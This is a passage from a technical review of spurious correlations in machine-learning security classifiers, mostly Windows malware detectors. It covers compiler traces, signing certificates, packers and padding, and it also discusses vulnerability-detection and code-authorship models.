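They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on each mix, using more than 56,000 static features. Every model had to reach at least 90% accuracy. They then applied TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a small decision tree to imitate a classifier and scores each feature by its importance in the tree. Security experts helped them look up the highest-scoring features in the files.

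### "QQSV" is machine code

When all the goodware was unpacked, the leading feature in four of the five runs was the string "QQSV", which is a piece of a program's code. The feature extractor counts any run of at least four printable characters as a string, and some x86 instructions are single bytes that also represent letters.

| Character | Byte | Instruction | Usual purpose at the start of a function |
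|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 51 | push ecx | Reserve four bytes for a local variable |
| Q | 51 | push ecx | Reserve four more bytes |
| S | 53 | push ebx | Save a register so that the function can reuse it |
| V | 56 | push esi | Save another register |

A compiler generates such instructions for any function that needs a little storage and two extra registers, whatever the function does. Mohammed and Zhang found the sequence in the code sections of unpacked files that also had a Rich header, so they attribute the sequence to Microsoft's compiler.

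"QQSV" occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked harmless files (69%) and in 339 to 373 of the 4,396 packed malicious files (about 8%), depending on the run. The paper's text gives at least 3,350 occurrences in the harmless files, but that figure matches the total for both classes in its table. A rule that labelled files with "QQSV" as harmless and all others as malware would be about 80% accurate. The detectors were more than 90% accurate, so they must have used other features.

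A similar string, "QQQQS3", was one of the most important in the models that Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained to assign malware to families in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*. They suggest that such strings may be tied to specific families. As machine code, the string is four push ecx instructions, a push ebx and the first byte of an exclusive-or, so it too could be the start of a compiled function.

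"QQSV" comes from Microsoft's compiler, but malware authors use that compiler too, so its origin does not explain why the string separates malware from benign programs. Packing would hide the string in malware whichever compiler was used, so it may mark unpacked code rather than a particular compiler. Counting the string in unpacked malware would test this, but the collection contains none.

The Rich header offers a partial check, because it also identifies Microsoft's tools but often survives packing. Aghakhani and colleagues packed the whole collection with nine common packers, and five of them, including UPX and Themida, always kept this header. If the compiler separated the classes, Rich header features should have been at least as prominent as "QQSV". None ranked in the top three in any of the five runs, which favours packing as the explanation.

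Aghakhani and colleagues also tested how a detector trained this way treats packed harmless files. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 3,956 unpacked harmless files and 3,956 packed malicious ones. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of the unpacked harmless files held back for testing, but 23.4% of the 12,647 packed harmless files. It classified the other packed harmless files correctly, so it had not simply learned to flag every packed file.

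The result was much worse in a stricter version of the test, for which the team packed both harmless and malicious programs themselves with the same nine packers. A detector trained on the packed malware and unpacked goodware flagged 99.8% of the packed goodware as malware. One likely reason for the difference is that harmless programs packed by their own publishers carry other signs of goodware, and the six-mix experiment suggests what these are.

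### Certificates replace the compiler trace

With 20% of the goodware packed, fragments of signing certificates became the leading features, and they remained so in every later mix. They come from the end of the file, where Windows programs store their digital signature. Certificates use an encoding called ASN.1, which marks each kind of entry with a numeric identifier, and several of the leading 6-grams are recognisable pieces of it:

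- 01 05 05 07 03 08 is the end of the identifier for certificates used in time-stamping, a service that records when a publisher signed a file.
- 86 F7 0D 01 09 05 is the end of the identifier for the signing time.
- 06 03 55 04 0B 13 introduces the name of an organisational unit.
- 04 06 13 02 55 53 is a country entry with the value "US".

None of these identifies a particular publisher. For example, the time-stamping identifier can appear in the signature of any program whose publisher used a time-stamping service. The table compares "QQSV" with two certificate fragments, using counts from one run per mix. The last column again shows the accuracy of a rule that labels files with the feature as harmless and all others as malware.

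| Mix and leading feature | Unpacked goodware with it | Packed goodware with it | Packed malware with it | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% packed: "QQSV" | 69% | none in this mix | 8% | 80% |
| 40% packed: time-stamping identifier | 61% | 67% | 4% | 80% |
| 80% packed: signing time | 62% | 69% | 6% | 81% |

Judging by the figures, the certificate fragment probably replaced "QQSV" because the certificate stays readable in a packed file, whereas "QQSV" does not. A publisher signs a program after packing it, because any later change to the code would invalidate the signature. If "QQSV" is as rare in packed goodware as in packed malware, its accuracy falls from 80% to about 68% when 40% of the goodware is packed, and to 50% when all of it is. The certificate fragment's accuracy stays near 80% throughout.

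If unpacked goodware carried the time-stamping identifier as often in the 0% mix as in the 40% mix, the identifier alone would have been about 79% accurate in the 0% mix too. The certificate was therefore probably almost as useful as "QQSV" even before packed goodware was added. Adding packed goodware made the compiler trace less useful, but the detector could still rely on the certificate, which is an equally simple feature.

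Fragments of text stored with two bytes per character, such as "sta" from "install", also became prominent among the leading n-grams. Mohammed and Zhang traced these to Windows function names, installer messages and the version information that also held the company name in the Group A files. With 40% of the goodware packed, "sta" appeared in 77% of the packed and 79% of the unpacked goodware, but in only 23% of the malware. In one run with 80% packed goodware, the leading feature was "://www", part of a web address.

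Whether a certificate is a spurious feature depends on the detector's purpose. A valid signature from a known publisher is reasonable evidence that a file is harmless, although Aghakhani and colleagues point out that malware such as Stuxnet and Flame carried valid signatures. A byte n-gram is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the file contains certificate data, not whether the signature is valid or who signed the file. About a third of the packed goodware in the 40% mix lacked the time-stamping identifier, and a detector that depended on it would tend to raise false alarms on software from developers who do not sign their programs.

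### Different packers in a fully packed mix

When all the files are packed, packing no longer predicts the label, but the choice of packer still can. Aghakhani and colleagues identified the packers of 9,448 files in their collection. They found dxpack in 2,293 malicious files and no harmless ones, and MPRESS in 955 malicious files and three harmless ones. Thirteen packers appeared only in malware. Others were common in both classes, such as Armadillo, with 676 malicious and 678 harmless files. Mohammed and Zhang did not match the packers across the classes, so their 100% mix removes only part of the association between packing and the label.

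Packers are also easy to tell apart. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier to name the packer of a file, and its precision and recall were 99.99% for each of the nine packers. They then trained malware detectors on goodware packed with four of the packers and malware packed with the other five, and tested them with the two groups swapped. Across every such split of the nine packers, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the swapped app markets and dates, the detectors had learned almost nothing except the association between packer and label in the training data.

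### How many of the important features reflect behaviour

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that more than 85–90% of the features TRUSTEE marked as important do not reflect malicious behaviour. The paper does not list all of these features with their labels, so readers cannot recompute the figure from it. It does list the top three features of each run for the mixes with 0%, 40% and 80% packed goodware, 45 entries in all.

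The paper treats opcode n-grams, short sequences of instruction names, as signs of behaviour. By that rule, 13 of the 45 entries (29%) are behavioural, and they account for about 19% of the importance in the list. Both shares exceed the 10–15% that the estimate leaves for behaviour. The less important features may contain fewer opcode sequences, which would reconcile the figures, but the published entries do not support the estimate.

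A larger problem is that the rule can count the same bytes as an artefact or as behaviour, depending on how they are recorded. "QQSV" is four push instructions. The authors labelled it an artefact because they traced it to a compiler, but as an opcode n-gram it would be "push push push push" and count as behaviour. Sequences on the list such as "jmp mov push push" could equally come from the compiler.

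In the one run that did not favour "QQSV", the leading feature is the sequence "inc add inc add", found in 78% of the unpacked goodware and 14% of the packed malware. It may come from text rather than code, because two-byte text in certain capital letters produces exactly this sequence when a disassembler treats it as instructions.

The list also contains four imported functions, all from the runtime library that Visual Basic programs use. One of them, for example, joins two pieces of text. These entries identify the programming language but show little about what a program does. The behavioural share of the 45 entries could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every opcode sequence comes from a compiler, to 38%, if the opcode sequences and the imports all count as behaviour.

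A feature called "similarity" was the second most important in three of the five runs on the 0% mix. It occurred in 28% of the goodware and about 70% of the malware, but it does not fit any of the nine feature families that Aghakhani and colleagues describe. According to the dataset's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the data file also holds columns that are not features, such as each file's source and the name of its packer. Mohammed and Zhang removed some of these columns, including two based on VirusTotal verdicts, but "similarity" may be one that they left in. They almost certainly removed the column that records whether a file is packed, because it would have separated the classes perfectly in the 0% mix.

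These doubts affect the percentage more than the broader finding. In 14 of the 15 runs on the list, the leading feature was "QQSV", a certificate fragment or the web address. Its importance was between 0.43 and 0.62, where 1 means the tree used no other feature.

### How far the repeated runs and other models confirm the result

The five runs on each mix are less independent than they appear. Mohammed and Zhang meant the samples to overlap as little as possible, but the 0% mix needs all 4,396 unpacked harmless files every time, so "QQSV" occurs exactly 3,018 times in the goodware in each run. Repeating the run on this mix changes the malware and the random start, but not the goodware. The mixes with mostly packed goodware have the same problem to a lesser degree. Five runs on the 100% mix without overlap would need 21,980 packed harmless files, and the collection has only 12,647.

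To see whether the result depended on TabNet, the authors repeated the experiment with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For the 0% mix, they report the same leading feature as for TabNet in every run, with importances that match to three decimal places (0.527, 0.454, 0.426, 0.525 and 0.505). Two such different models are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. Most likely, the TabNet figures were copied into the wrong table, in which case the paper contains no XGBoost result for this mix.

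The results for the 40% and 80% mixes differ between the models, and they support the finding on certificates. The leading feature was a certificate fragment in all ten XGBoost runs on these mixes. With 20% of the goodware packed, XGBoost relied most on "QQSV" in one run, on certificate fragments in two, and on the text " Code " and "oratio" (part of "Corporation") in the other two.

A further experiment used XGBoost on the EMBER dataset to see whether the pattern extended to other files. TRUSTEE produced extremely simple trees in all three runs. One tree used only a measure of how random the bytes are, and another used only the import of GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen. The third used two features, the number of web addresses and the frequency of one byte value. Mohammed and Zhang conclude that the classifier depends on a single feature at a time.

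That is hard to reconcile with the classifier's reported accuracy of more than 95%. Among programs that Aghakhani and colleagues packed with UPX, 34% of the harmless ones and 15% of the malicious ones import GetDC. A rule based on this import would be right about 59% of the time. EMBER's files are different, but GetDC is a common drawing function and is very unlikely to separate its classes with 95% accuracy by itself. The trees were probably too small to imitate the classifier properly. Mohammed and Zhang do not report how often the trees and the classifiers agreed, so the EMBER runs are weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

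In the six-mix experiment, Mohammed and Zhang also did not test what happens when a leading feature disappears, either by deleting the certificates or by retraining without them. Nor did they train a detector on one mix and test it on another. Their importance scores show which features were used by the trees that imitate the detector, and the evidence of errors comes mostly from the earlier study.

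### What static features reveal about packed programs

Aghakhani and colleagues had already trained a random forest on datasets in which the packed share of the goodware varied in steps of five percentage points. Byte n-grams made up 44 of its 50 most important features when no goodware was packed, and 48 or 49 in the other mixes they list. The later experiment explains what such n-grams contain. In the earlier study, as packed goodware replaced unpacked goodware in training, false alarms on packed programs fell but those on unpacked programs rose from 3% to 16%, so a dataset made up only of packed files creates a new weakness.

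To see how well static features distinguish packed malware from packed goodware, the team trained and tested a separate detector for each of the nine packers. Each used only files packed with that packer, so the packer could not predict the label. The F1 scores were between 0.92 and 0.97. Packers evidently leave some information about the original program readable:

- Themida keeps the Rich header, and a detector that used only this header was 89% accurate on files packed with it.
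- UPX keeps one imported function from each library that the original program used, and imports alone gave 89% accuracy.
- Fields in the PE header gave more than 90% for every packer. The most important was usually the size of the program's initialised data.
- Most packers keep the start of any archive in the CAB format, which installers often use, inside the file. In the original collection, 6,717 harmless files and 1,269 malicious ones had such an archive.

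All of this helps to predict the label, but little of it describes what the program does. The team confirmed this with its own packer, which encrypts the entire program and places it in a file that is otherwise the same for every program. A detector was still 73% accurate on these files, because the harmless programs in the collection were larger and encryption preserves size. Without file size and entropy, accuracy fell to 57%. It fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the team also reselected the n-grams and strings on a balanced set of encrypted files.

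What a detector learns from one set of packers does not reliably transfer to another. The team held out each of the nine packers in turn, training a detector on the other eight and testing it on the one left out. The false alarm rate on harmless files was between 5% and 17% for six packers, but 44% for tElock, 47% for PECompact and 83% for kkrunchy. The detector relied on version information, which kkrunchy removes. Another detector, trained on all nine packers, missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection, where attackers often use their own packers.

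Using fewer features reduced false positives in one case. A detector trained on the original collection flagged 75% of the harmless programs that the team packed with Petite. A version that used only the Rich header flagged 8% and missed less than 2% of the malware. However, the test files were packed copies of programs from the same collection, so this version may have recognised headers from training. It flagged almost every harmless file when the team used packers that usually remove the header.

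Dambra and colleagues studied a collection that was not built around packing, with 67,000 malicious files from 670 families and 16,611 harmless files. The share of packed files in a family had practically no correlation (0.015) with how well a static model detected that family. Byte n-grams accounted for 49% of the model's feature importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while the share of opcode n-grams fell from 23% to 8%. The model apparently relied on other bytes in place of the hidden code. These results agree with the finding that packing does not defeat a static detector. The correlation covers only malware, so it leaves open whether the detector wrongly flags packed goodware.

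### Packing in other collections and commercial products

How well packing predicts the label depends on the collection and on what researchers count as packing. Aghakhani and colleagues found that, among files the security vendor received from its customers, about 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the goodware was packed. *ViPER* (2026), a study of a detector that treats programs as images, reports that 76.2% of 100,000 malware files and 73.1% of 100,000 goodware files were packed. It counts installers as packed, which probably explains much of the higher figure for goodware. Under that definition, the rule "packed means malware" would label only 52% of these files correctly.

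Commercial products appeared to associate packing with malware. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer to VirusTotal. They examined the results from six products whose makers describe them as machine-learning detectors that use only static features. These products flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. One of them flagged 78.4% of the harmless programs packed with UPX and 77.6% of the malicious ones, so its verdicts on these files were almost useless for telling the two groups apart. Repacking a signed program also invalidates its signature, which may have contributed to the false alarms.

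Such errors can return to the training data. When researchers label files by VirusTotal's verdicts, they label packed goodware as malware if enough products flag it. If they also accept only files without detections as goodware, they exclude most of the remaining packed programs from that class. A detector trained on these labels would learn the same association between packing and malware, and its false alarms would count as correct detections on a test set labelled the same way.

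## Compiler padding, file headers and build tools in other Windows detectors

The detectors described so far use features that their developers chose, such as byte n-grams and imports. Some neural networks instead learn their own features from a file's raw bytes, which still contain every artefact in the file, including the headers, padding and certificate. Studies of two such networks trace part of their output to bytes that depend on the linker rather than on what the program does.

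### Networks that read raw bytes

The best-known of these networks is MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. It processes a file in five steps:

1. It reads the first 2 MB. If the file is shorter, it fills the gap with a special symbol, 256, which cannot be a real byte because bytes run from 0 to 255.
2. It replaces each byte with eight numbers, called an embedding, which it learns in training. Byte values have no useful order, since the same byte can be a letter, part of an instruction or part of an image.
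3. It compares each successive block of 500 bytes with 128 learned patterns, or filters.
4. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file.
5. It combines these responses into a probability that the file is malware.

The fourth step suits PE files, whose parts can come in almost any order. It also lets a small malicious part affect the result for an otherwise harmless file. However, the blocks always start at multiples of 500 bytes, so the start of the header has the same position in the first block of every file, while a routine in the code may begin anywhere in a block. This probably makes patterns in the header easier to learn.

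*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) examined a network, later called BBDNN, that has five layers of filters instead of one but reads only the first 100 KB of a file. Each filter in the first layer covers 11 bytes, and later layers combine these short patterns into larger ones.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Researchers use attribution methods to find out which bytes led to a verdict. These methods score each input feature by its contribution. The calculation used for DREBIN multiplies each feature's weight by its value, but a neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. An obvious substitute is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly.

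*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can miss an input's contribution to the output. In its example, the function F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

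IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i numbers the features, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates the integral by averaging between 20 and 300 gradients. Several sets of axioms single out this method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each fixes the path in advance.

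The baseline represents the absence of a signal, such as a black image for a network that classifies photographs. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) considered two baselines for MalConv, an empty file, which consists only of the symbol 256, and a file of zero bytes. They chose the empty file because the network did not respond to it, whereas the zero-filled file scored 20% for malware.

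The choice of baseline determines whether padding can receive any attribution. Linkers often fill the space between sections with zeros. With a zero-filled baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero for each of these bytes, so their attribution would also be zero, however much the network relied on them. An empty baseline allows padding to receive attribution, but the score is then relative to having no data there.

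### File headers and the Microsoft linker

In the original MalConv paper, Raff and colleagues took a network trained on the antivirus company's files and recorded which block of a file produced each filter's strongest response. They used 224 files from the Group A test set described earlier. The PE header contained 61% of the blocks that pointed to malware and 58% of those that pointed to goodware, while the usual code sections contained only 13% and 15%. The team saw this as progress because n-gram models trained on the same data had taken almost all their information from the header.

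A detector can be fairly accurate using only the PE header. One network that did this was 90.8% accurate on the Group A test files and 83.7% on Group B, compared with 88.1% and 89.6% for MalConv. But some header fields, such as the size of the code, depend partly on the program itself, so a detector that relies on the header is not always relying on an artefact.

Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that its developers had trained on EMBER with a 1 MB input size. In one malicious program they show in detail, some DOS header bytes counted towards malware and others towards goodware. Windows uses only two values in this header, the opening letters "MZ" and the address of the PE header. The code section strongly influenced the verdict, but the main PE headers outweighed it.

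Demetrio and colleagues treat the weight on the DOS header as a sign of a spurious correlation, and note that most of its bytes are the same in every Windows program. A byte that never varies cannot separate malware from goodware, but it can still receive attribution, because the attributions must add up to the difference in output between an empty file and a real program. A detector could use the DOS header as an artefact only where its contents vary, for example because two linkers write different default text after it.

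Coull and Gardner found a broader range of features in BBDNN. They trained three versions on between 7 and 16 million files, and used a method related to integrated gradients to examine six files from three ransomware families. Import names were important at every level of the network. When they traced the final scores back to individual bytes, they found that the network also responded to a checksum field set to zero and to a missing header entry for a signing certificate. They credit the network's depth and the amount of training data for features that resemble those an expert would choose. But experts also choose features that reflect how a developer built or signed a program.

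In several of the ransomware files, including the WannaCry worm, the strongest evidence for goodware came from the area of the Rich header. Microsoft's linker scrambles this header, so the network was unlikely to be using the tool versions in it. Coull and Gardner believe that the network detected the header's presence from the position of a string that directly follows it. The header's presence could suggest goodware because only Microsoft's linker adds it, and a considerable share of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi.

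If they are right, the network relied on which linker built each file. The evidence is more specific than that for the string "QQSV", which may only mark unpacked code. The trace also did harm, because it made real ransomware look more like goodware. However, the explanation rests on six files, and the authors did not test how the scores changed without the header. They regard the feature the network learned as useful, but it is useful only as long as malware authors use Microsoft's linker less often than other developers do.

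Coull and Gardner also found a filter that responded only to padding between sections. It was the most active first-layer filter in the version they trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. That version had the lowest F1 score of the three on newer files, 0.869 compared with 0.919 and 0.943 for the other two.

### How much attribution falls on padding

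Other researchers, including Bose, Barao and Liu in a 2020 analysis of MalConv, had also pointed to features that should be useless for detecting malware. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much such features matter. They applied EMBER-trained versions of MalConv and BBDNN to 210 malicious and 210 harmless files. The malware consisted of 30 files from each of seven categories, such as ransomware and keyloggers. The harmless files all came from the system folder of one fresh Windows 11 installation.

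For each file, they computed integrated gradients from an empty baseline in 50 steps. They then squared the attributions, added them up within each part of the file and divided each sum by the total for the whole file. The table shows the averages. The last column is the remainder, assuming the other four parts do not overlap.

| Network and files | DOS header | Padding between sections | Code | Appended data | Rest of the file |
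|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, goodware | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| MalConv, malware | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.33 |
| BBDNN, goodware | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.09 |
| BBDNN, malware | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract states that deep networks achieve their performance "by exploiting spurious correlations", but the figures support a weaker claim. Code accounts for about half of the total in every row, and on malware the DOS header and padding together account for less than a fifth. Padding is prominent only on the harmless files, where it accounts for about a quarter of the total for MalConv and two fifths for BBDNN.

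To rank the networks, Perasso and colleagues subtract the combined share of the DOS header, padding and appended data from the share of the code. They report scores of 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for BBDNN. Recalculating from the shares in their table gives 0.291 and 0.232, so BBDNN's published score is somewhat too high. The average also hides a large difference between the classes:

| Files | MalConv | BBDNN |
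|---|---|---|
| Goodware | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Malware | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Both, recalculated | 0.29 | 0.23 |

On harmless files, BBDNN gives padding and the DOS header almost as much weight as code, but it has the better score on malware. A ranking based on the average therefore depends on the proportion of malware among the files.

The amount of padding in a file depends partly on the linker's settings, and one publisher may use the same settings for many programs. The high shares on goodware could therefore reflect the way Microsoft builds its system files. The networks were trained on EMBER, so they did not learn this from the 210 files, but goodware from other publishers might give quite different shares.

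Squaring the attributions also gives extra weight to large values. If one part of a file has a single byte with an attribution of 10 and another part has 100 bytes with an attribution of 1 each, both have a sum of squares of 100, although the second part has ten times the total attribution. Squaring removes the sign as well, so the shares can't be used to tell whether padding counted towards goodware or malware.

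The code share does not measure behaviour either, because it includes the instructions that a compiler puts at the start of many functions and any filler bytes between functions. When a malware file had no section named .text, the team used the first executable section, which in a packed file may hold the packer's code rather than the program's own.

The zeros for appended data probably result from the networks' limited input. Most of the files were longer than the 1 MB that MalConv reads, and BBDNN reads only the first 100 KB, so the networks often did not process the end of the file. Appended data can be important. Vitale (2025), in *On Malware Diversity and Similarity*, found it in 47% of the malware he examined. About 6% of the appended data consisted of compressed archives and 9% of complete PE files.

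Attribution shows where a network's output comes from, but a drop in performance when padding changes is stronger evidence that padding matters. *Padding Matters* (2025) reports such a drop for the different task of finding where each function in a program begins. It compared five tools based on hand-written rules with three machine-learning tools, using Windows programs with more than a million functions. The machine-learning tools failed badly when a compiler used an unfamiliar style of padding. The paper suggests that a spurious correlation is the cause, although the training data may also have contained too few examples of that style.

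### Detection rates by language and compiler

Commercial antivirus products also vary in how well they detect malware built with different tools. In *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025) looked up 399,043 malicious Windows programs on VirusTotal. They compared detection rates by programming language and compiler, at the first submission and in the latest scan.

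Detection rates differed widely at both times, with larger differences among less common languages and compilers. The team expected rare languages to have low rates, because antivirus companies have few samples to base reliable rules on. But rare compilers had a stronger effect. Even malware in a well-known language had a low detection rate if its author used an uncommon compiler.

Low detection rates for rare compilers are better explained by a lack of examples than by products treating a compiler as a sign of goodware. Different compilers can turn the same source code into different instructions, and a signature or classifier based on one version may not detect another. A detector with the shortcut that Coull and Gardner describe would tend to make the opposite error and score a program from an unusual compiler as more suspicious, because the program would lack the trace of Microsoft's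 linker.

The collection contains only malware, so it cannot be used to test whether harmless programs from the same compilers cause false alarms. Comparing both error rates would help to separate the two explanations. If a detector has learned to treat a compiler as a sign that a program is harmless, it should miss malware from that compiler and raise few false alarms on harmless programs from it. A detector trained on too few examples from the compiler should instead have difficulty telling the two classes apart. Malware families are also built with different tools, so some of the variation may be due to the families themselves.

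In a second collection of 2,190 programs linked to organised hacking groups, Apostolopoulos and colleagues also found a shift over time from Microsoft C++ towards a wider range of languages and compilers. A detector that had learned to associate Microsoft's tools with goodware would be relying on a pattern that attackers keep changing.

### Why unrelated malware families look alike

Build tools can also make malicious programs with no common author or purpose resemble each other. Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues studied this in *Family Ties* (2025), using 79,993 malicious files labelled by family, with 1,177 families in total. They clustered the files by one static feature at a time, usually grouping files with the same value. They measured precision as the share of files that belong to the most common family in their cluster.

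A file with a unique value forms its own cluster, which counts as correct, so the table also gives the precision without these single-file clusters. For the last column, the team assigned a separate cluster to each of 35,766 files made with packers, installers and similar tools.

| Feature | All files | Without single-file clusters | Tool-built files separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing certificate | 0.994 | 0.934 | 0.999 |
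| Similarity of the whole file (SSDeep) | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.991 |
| Selected header fields (PEhash) | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| Icon | 0.888 | 0.734 | 0.963 |
| Rich header | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.959 |
| Import table | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.976 |

All ten of the largest Rich header clusters contained more than one malware family. The NSIS installer probably explains one cluster. The others contained files from various packers and other tools, and the authors suspect that the makers of these tools had used the same compilers. So a Rich header can describe how someone built the packer or installer without revealing anything about the malware inside.

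For the two features that compare whole files, up to 45% of the mixed clusters consisted entirely of files from one such tool. The third-largest SSDeep cluster, for example, held 173 files from 19 families, all made with a program that turns AutoIt scripts into PE files. Vitale and colleagues caution that these findings are only correlations. Some certificate clusters also consisted entirely of files from one installer, although an installer does not determine who signs the file.

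The gains in the last column are partly automatic, because a cluster with one file cannot mix families. The team moved 45% of the files. If they had picked these at random, each file would have had a 55% chance of staying. Errors would then have fallen by about 70% (1 − 0.55²) in the most favourable case, where every mixed cluster is a pair. Errors for the import table fell by 81%, more than random removal would explain. Those for the Rich header fell by 64%, so the effect of the tools is less certain there.

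This experiment shows that build tools leave strong similarities in static features, but it used no trained detector and no goodware, so it doesn't show that any detector relies on them. Some of these similarities are still a problem for detectors. After removing the appended data, the team found the same program in files from 12 malware families. It was a standard template that 7-Zip uses for self-extracting archives, with the archive itself in the appended data. A network that reads only the start of such a file may get the same bytes from malware as from a harmless archive.

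## The same fault in other security classifiers

Security researchers also train classifiers to find vulnerabilities in source code, identify a program's author, detect network attacks and filter malicious instructions to language models. Datasets for all of these tasks contain spurious features, but the evidence that the classifiers rely on them is stronger for some tasks than for others.

### A review of 30 papers

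Arp and colleagues, who ran the Google Play experiment described earlier, also reviewed 30 papers published at four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and NDSS) over the previous ten years. The papers cover eleven topics, from malware and network intrusion to online scams and ad blocking. They checked each paper for ten common mistakes in the use of machine learning, including spurious correlations.

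Two reviewers from a pool of six assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. If they were still unsure, they chose the milder rating. The team refined its criteria twice during the review and each time reassessed the papers it had already assessed. Before the discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and values above 0.8 count as reliable. The study gives no separate figure for spurious correlations, which may have been harder to judge than other mistakes.

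Spurious correlations were present in six of the papers (20%), not counting those in which they were only partly present. By the same standard, sampling bias was present in 60%, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the same study. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90%.

The 20% is also a minimum. The reviewers often could not tell whether a model relied on artefacts, because its developers had not tried to explain its decisions. The reviewers rated such papers "unclear from text" and did not count them as affected, so leaving out that analysis could spare a paper a bad rating. The team also chose papers that use machine learning prominently, rather than a random sample, so the percentages do not give a rate for security research as a whole.

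### Vulnerability discovery

VulDeePecker is a neural network that labels short pieces of C or C++ code as vulnerable or safe. Arp and colleagues tested it on code that uses buffers, which are fixed-size areas of memory. If a program writes more data to a buffer than it can hold, the excess overwrites other memory, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. The dataset, published by VulDeePecker's developers, has 39,757 snippets that use buffers, 26% of them labelled vulnerable.

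The team read a random sample of snippets and noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. They then counted the sizes in the whole dataset.

| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in safe code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

Since 74% of all snippets are safe, a size unrelated to the label would occur in safe snippets about 74% of the time. Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 are therefore strong signs of safe code, but they occur only 242 times in total, too rarely to explain much of a classifier's accuracy. VulDeePecker's preprocessing also removes the exact sizes by replacing numbers with generic tokens such as INT0 and INT1, and it cuts each snippet to 50 tokens.

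To find out what the network used instead, the team applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, and recorded the ten most important tokens in each snippet. INT1 was among them in 70.8% of the snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1% and an asterisk in 47.2%. Arp and colleagues conclude that the network relies on combinations of artefacts, because the INT tokens often stand for buffer sizes, while brackets and commas are common in both classes. But a token that is common in both classes can still be part of a meaningful pattern, so the list alone does not show whether the network relies on artefacts.

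A comparison with simpler models gives better evidence. The team trained a linear classifier on sequences of three tokens, ignoring where in the snippet they occurred, and used an automated tool, AutoSklearn, to combine standard models. The table shows the share of vulnerable snippets each model found when it wrongly flagged 2.9% of the safe ones.

| Model | Parameters | Vulnerable snippets found |
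|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 81.8% |
| Linear classifier | 66,000 | 96.3% |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 89.4% |

VulDeePecker missed 18% of the vulnerable snippets, while a linear classifier limited to three tokens at a time missed 4%. VulDeePecker is designed to capture the order of tokens across a whole snippet, but the simpler model did better without that information. VulDeePecker therefore probably combines individual tokens rather than following how data moves through the code.

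The preprocessing is another reason for doubt, because it removes numbers and cuts snippets short, which can make it impossible to tell whether the data fits into the buffer. A classifier that reliably labels such snippets correctly must be using something other than the vulnerability. Arp and colleagues do not report how many snippets this affects.

### Code authorship

A classifier can identify who wrote a piece of code from the programmer's habits in layout, syntax and program structure. Researchers often test such classifiers on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming competition. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 competition. The files came from 204 programmers who each solved the same eight problems, so a classifier cannot identify a programmer by the subject of the code.

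The competition introduces a different artefact. Participants work under time pressure, and most paste a personal template of useful functions into every entry, whether or not the problem requires them. The same unused code then appears in a programmer's training and test files, so a classifier can identify the programmer by recognising the copied text without learning anything about coding style.

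The team wrote a tool that removes unused code and applied it to two leading methods. When they removed the code only from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6% lower than the original for one method and 7% lower for the other.

The larger drop shows how heavily the original classifiers depended on the templates, though part of it may have occurred because the altered files no longer looked like the training data. The smaller drop shows that other features could replace most of what the templates contributed. Both methods could have learned more reliable features from the start, but the templates were easier to use.

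Unlike a compiler trace, a template comes from the programmer, so it is a valid clue to authorship within the competition. It becomes spurious when the goal is to recognise the same person's code elsewhere, where the template will usually be missing.

### Network intrusion detection

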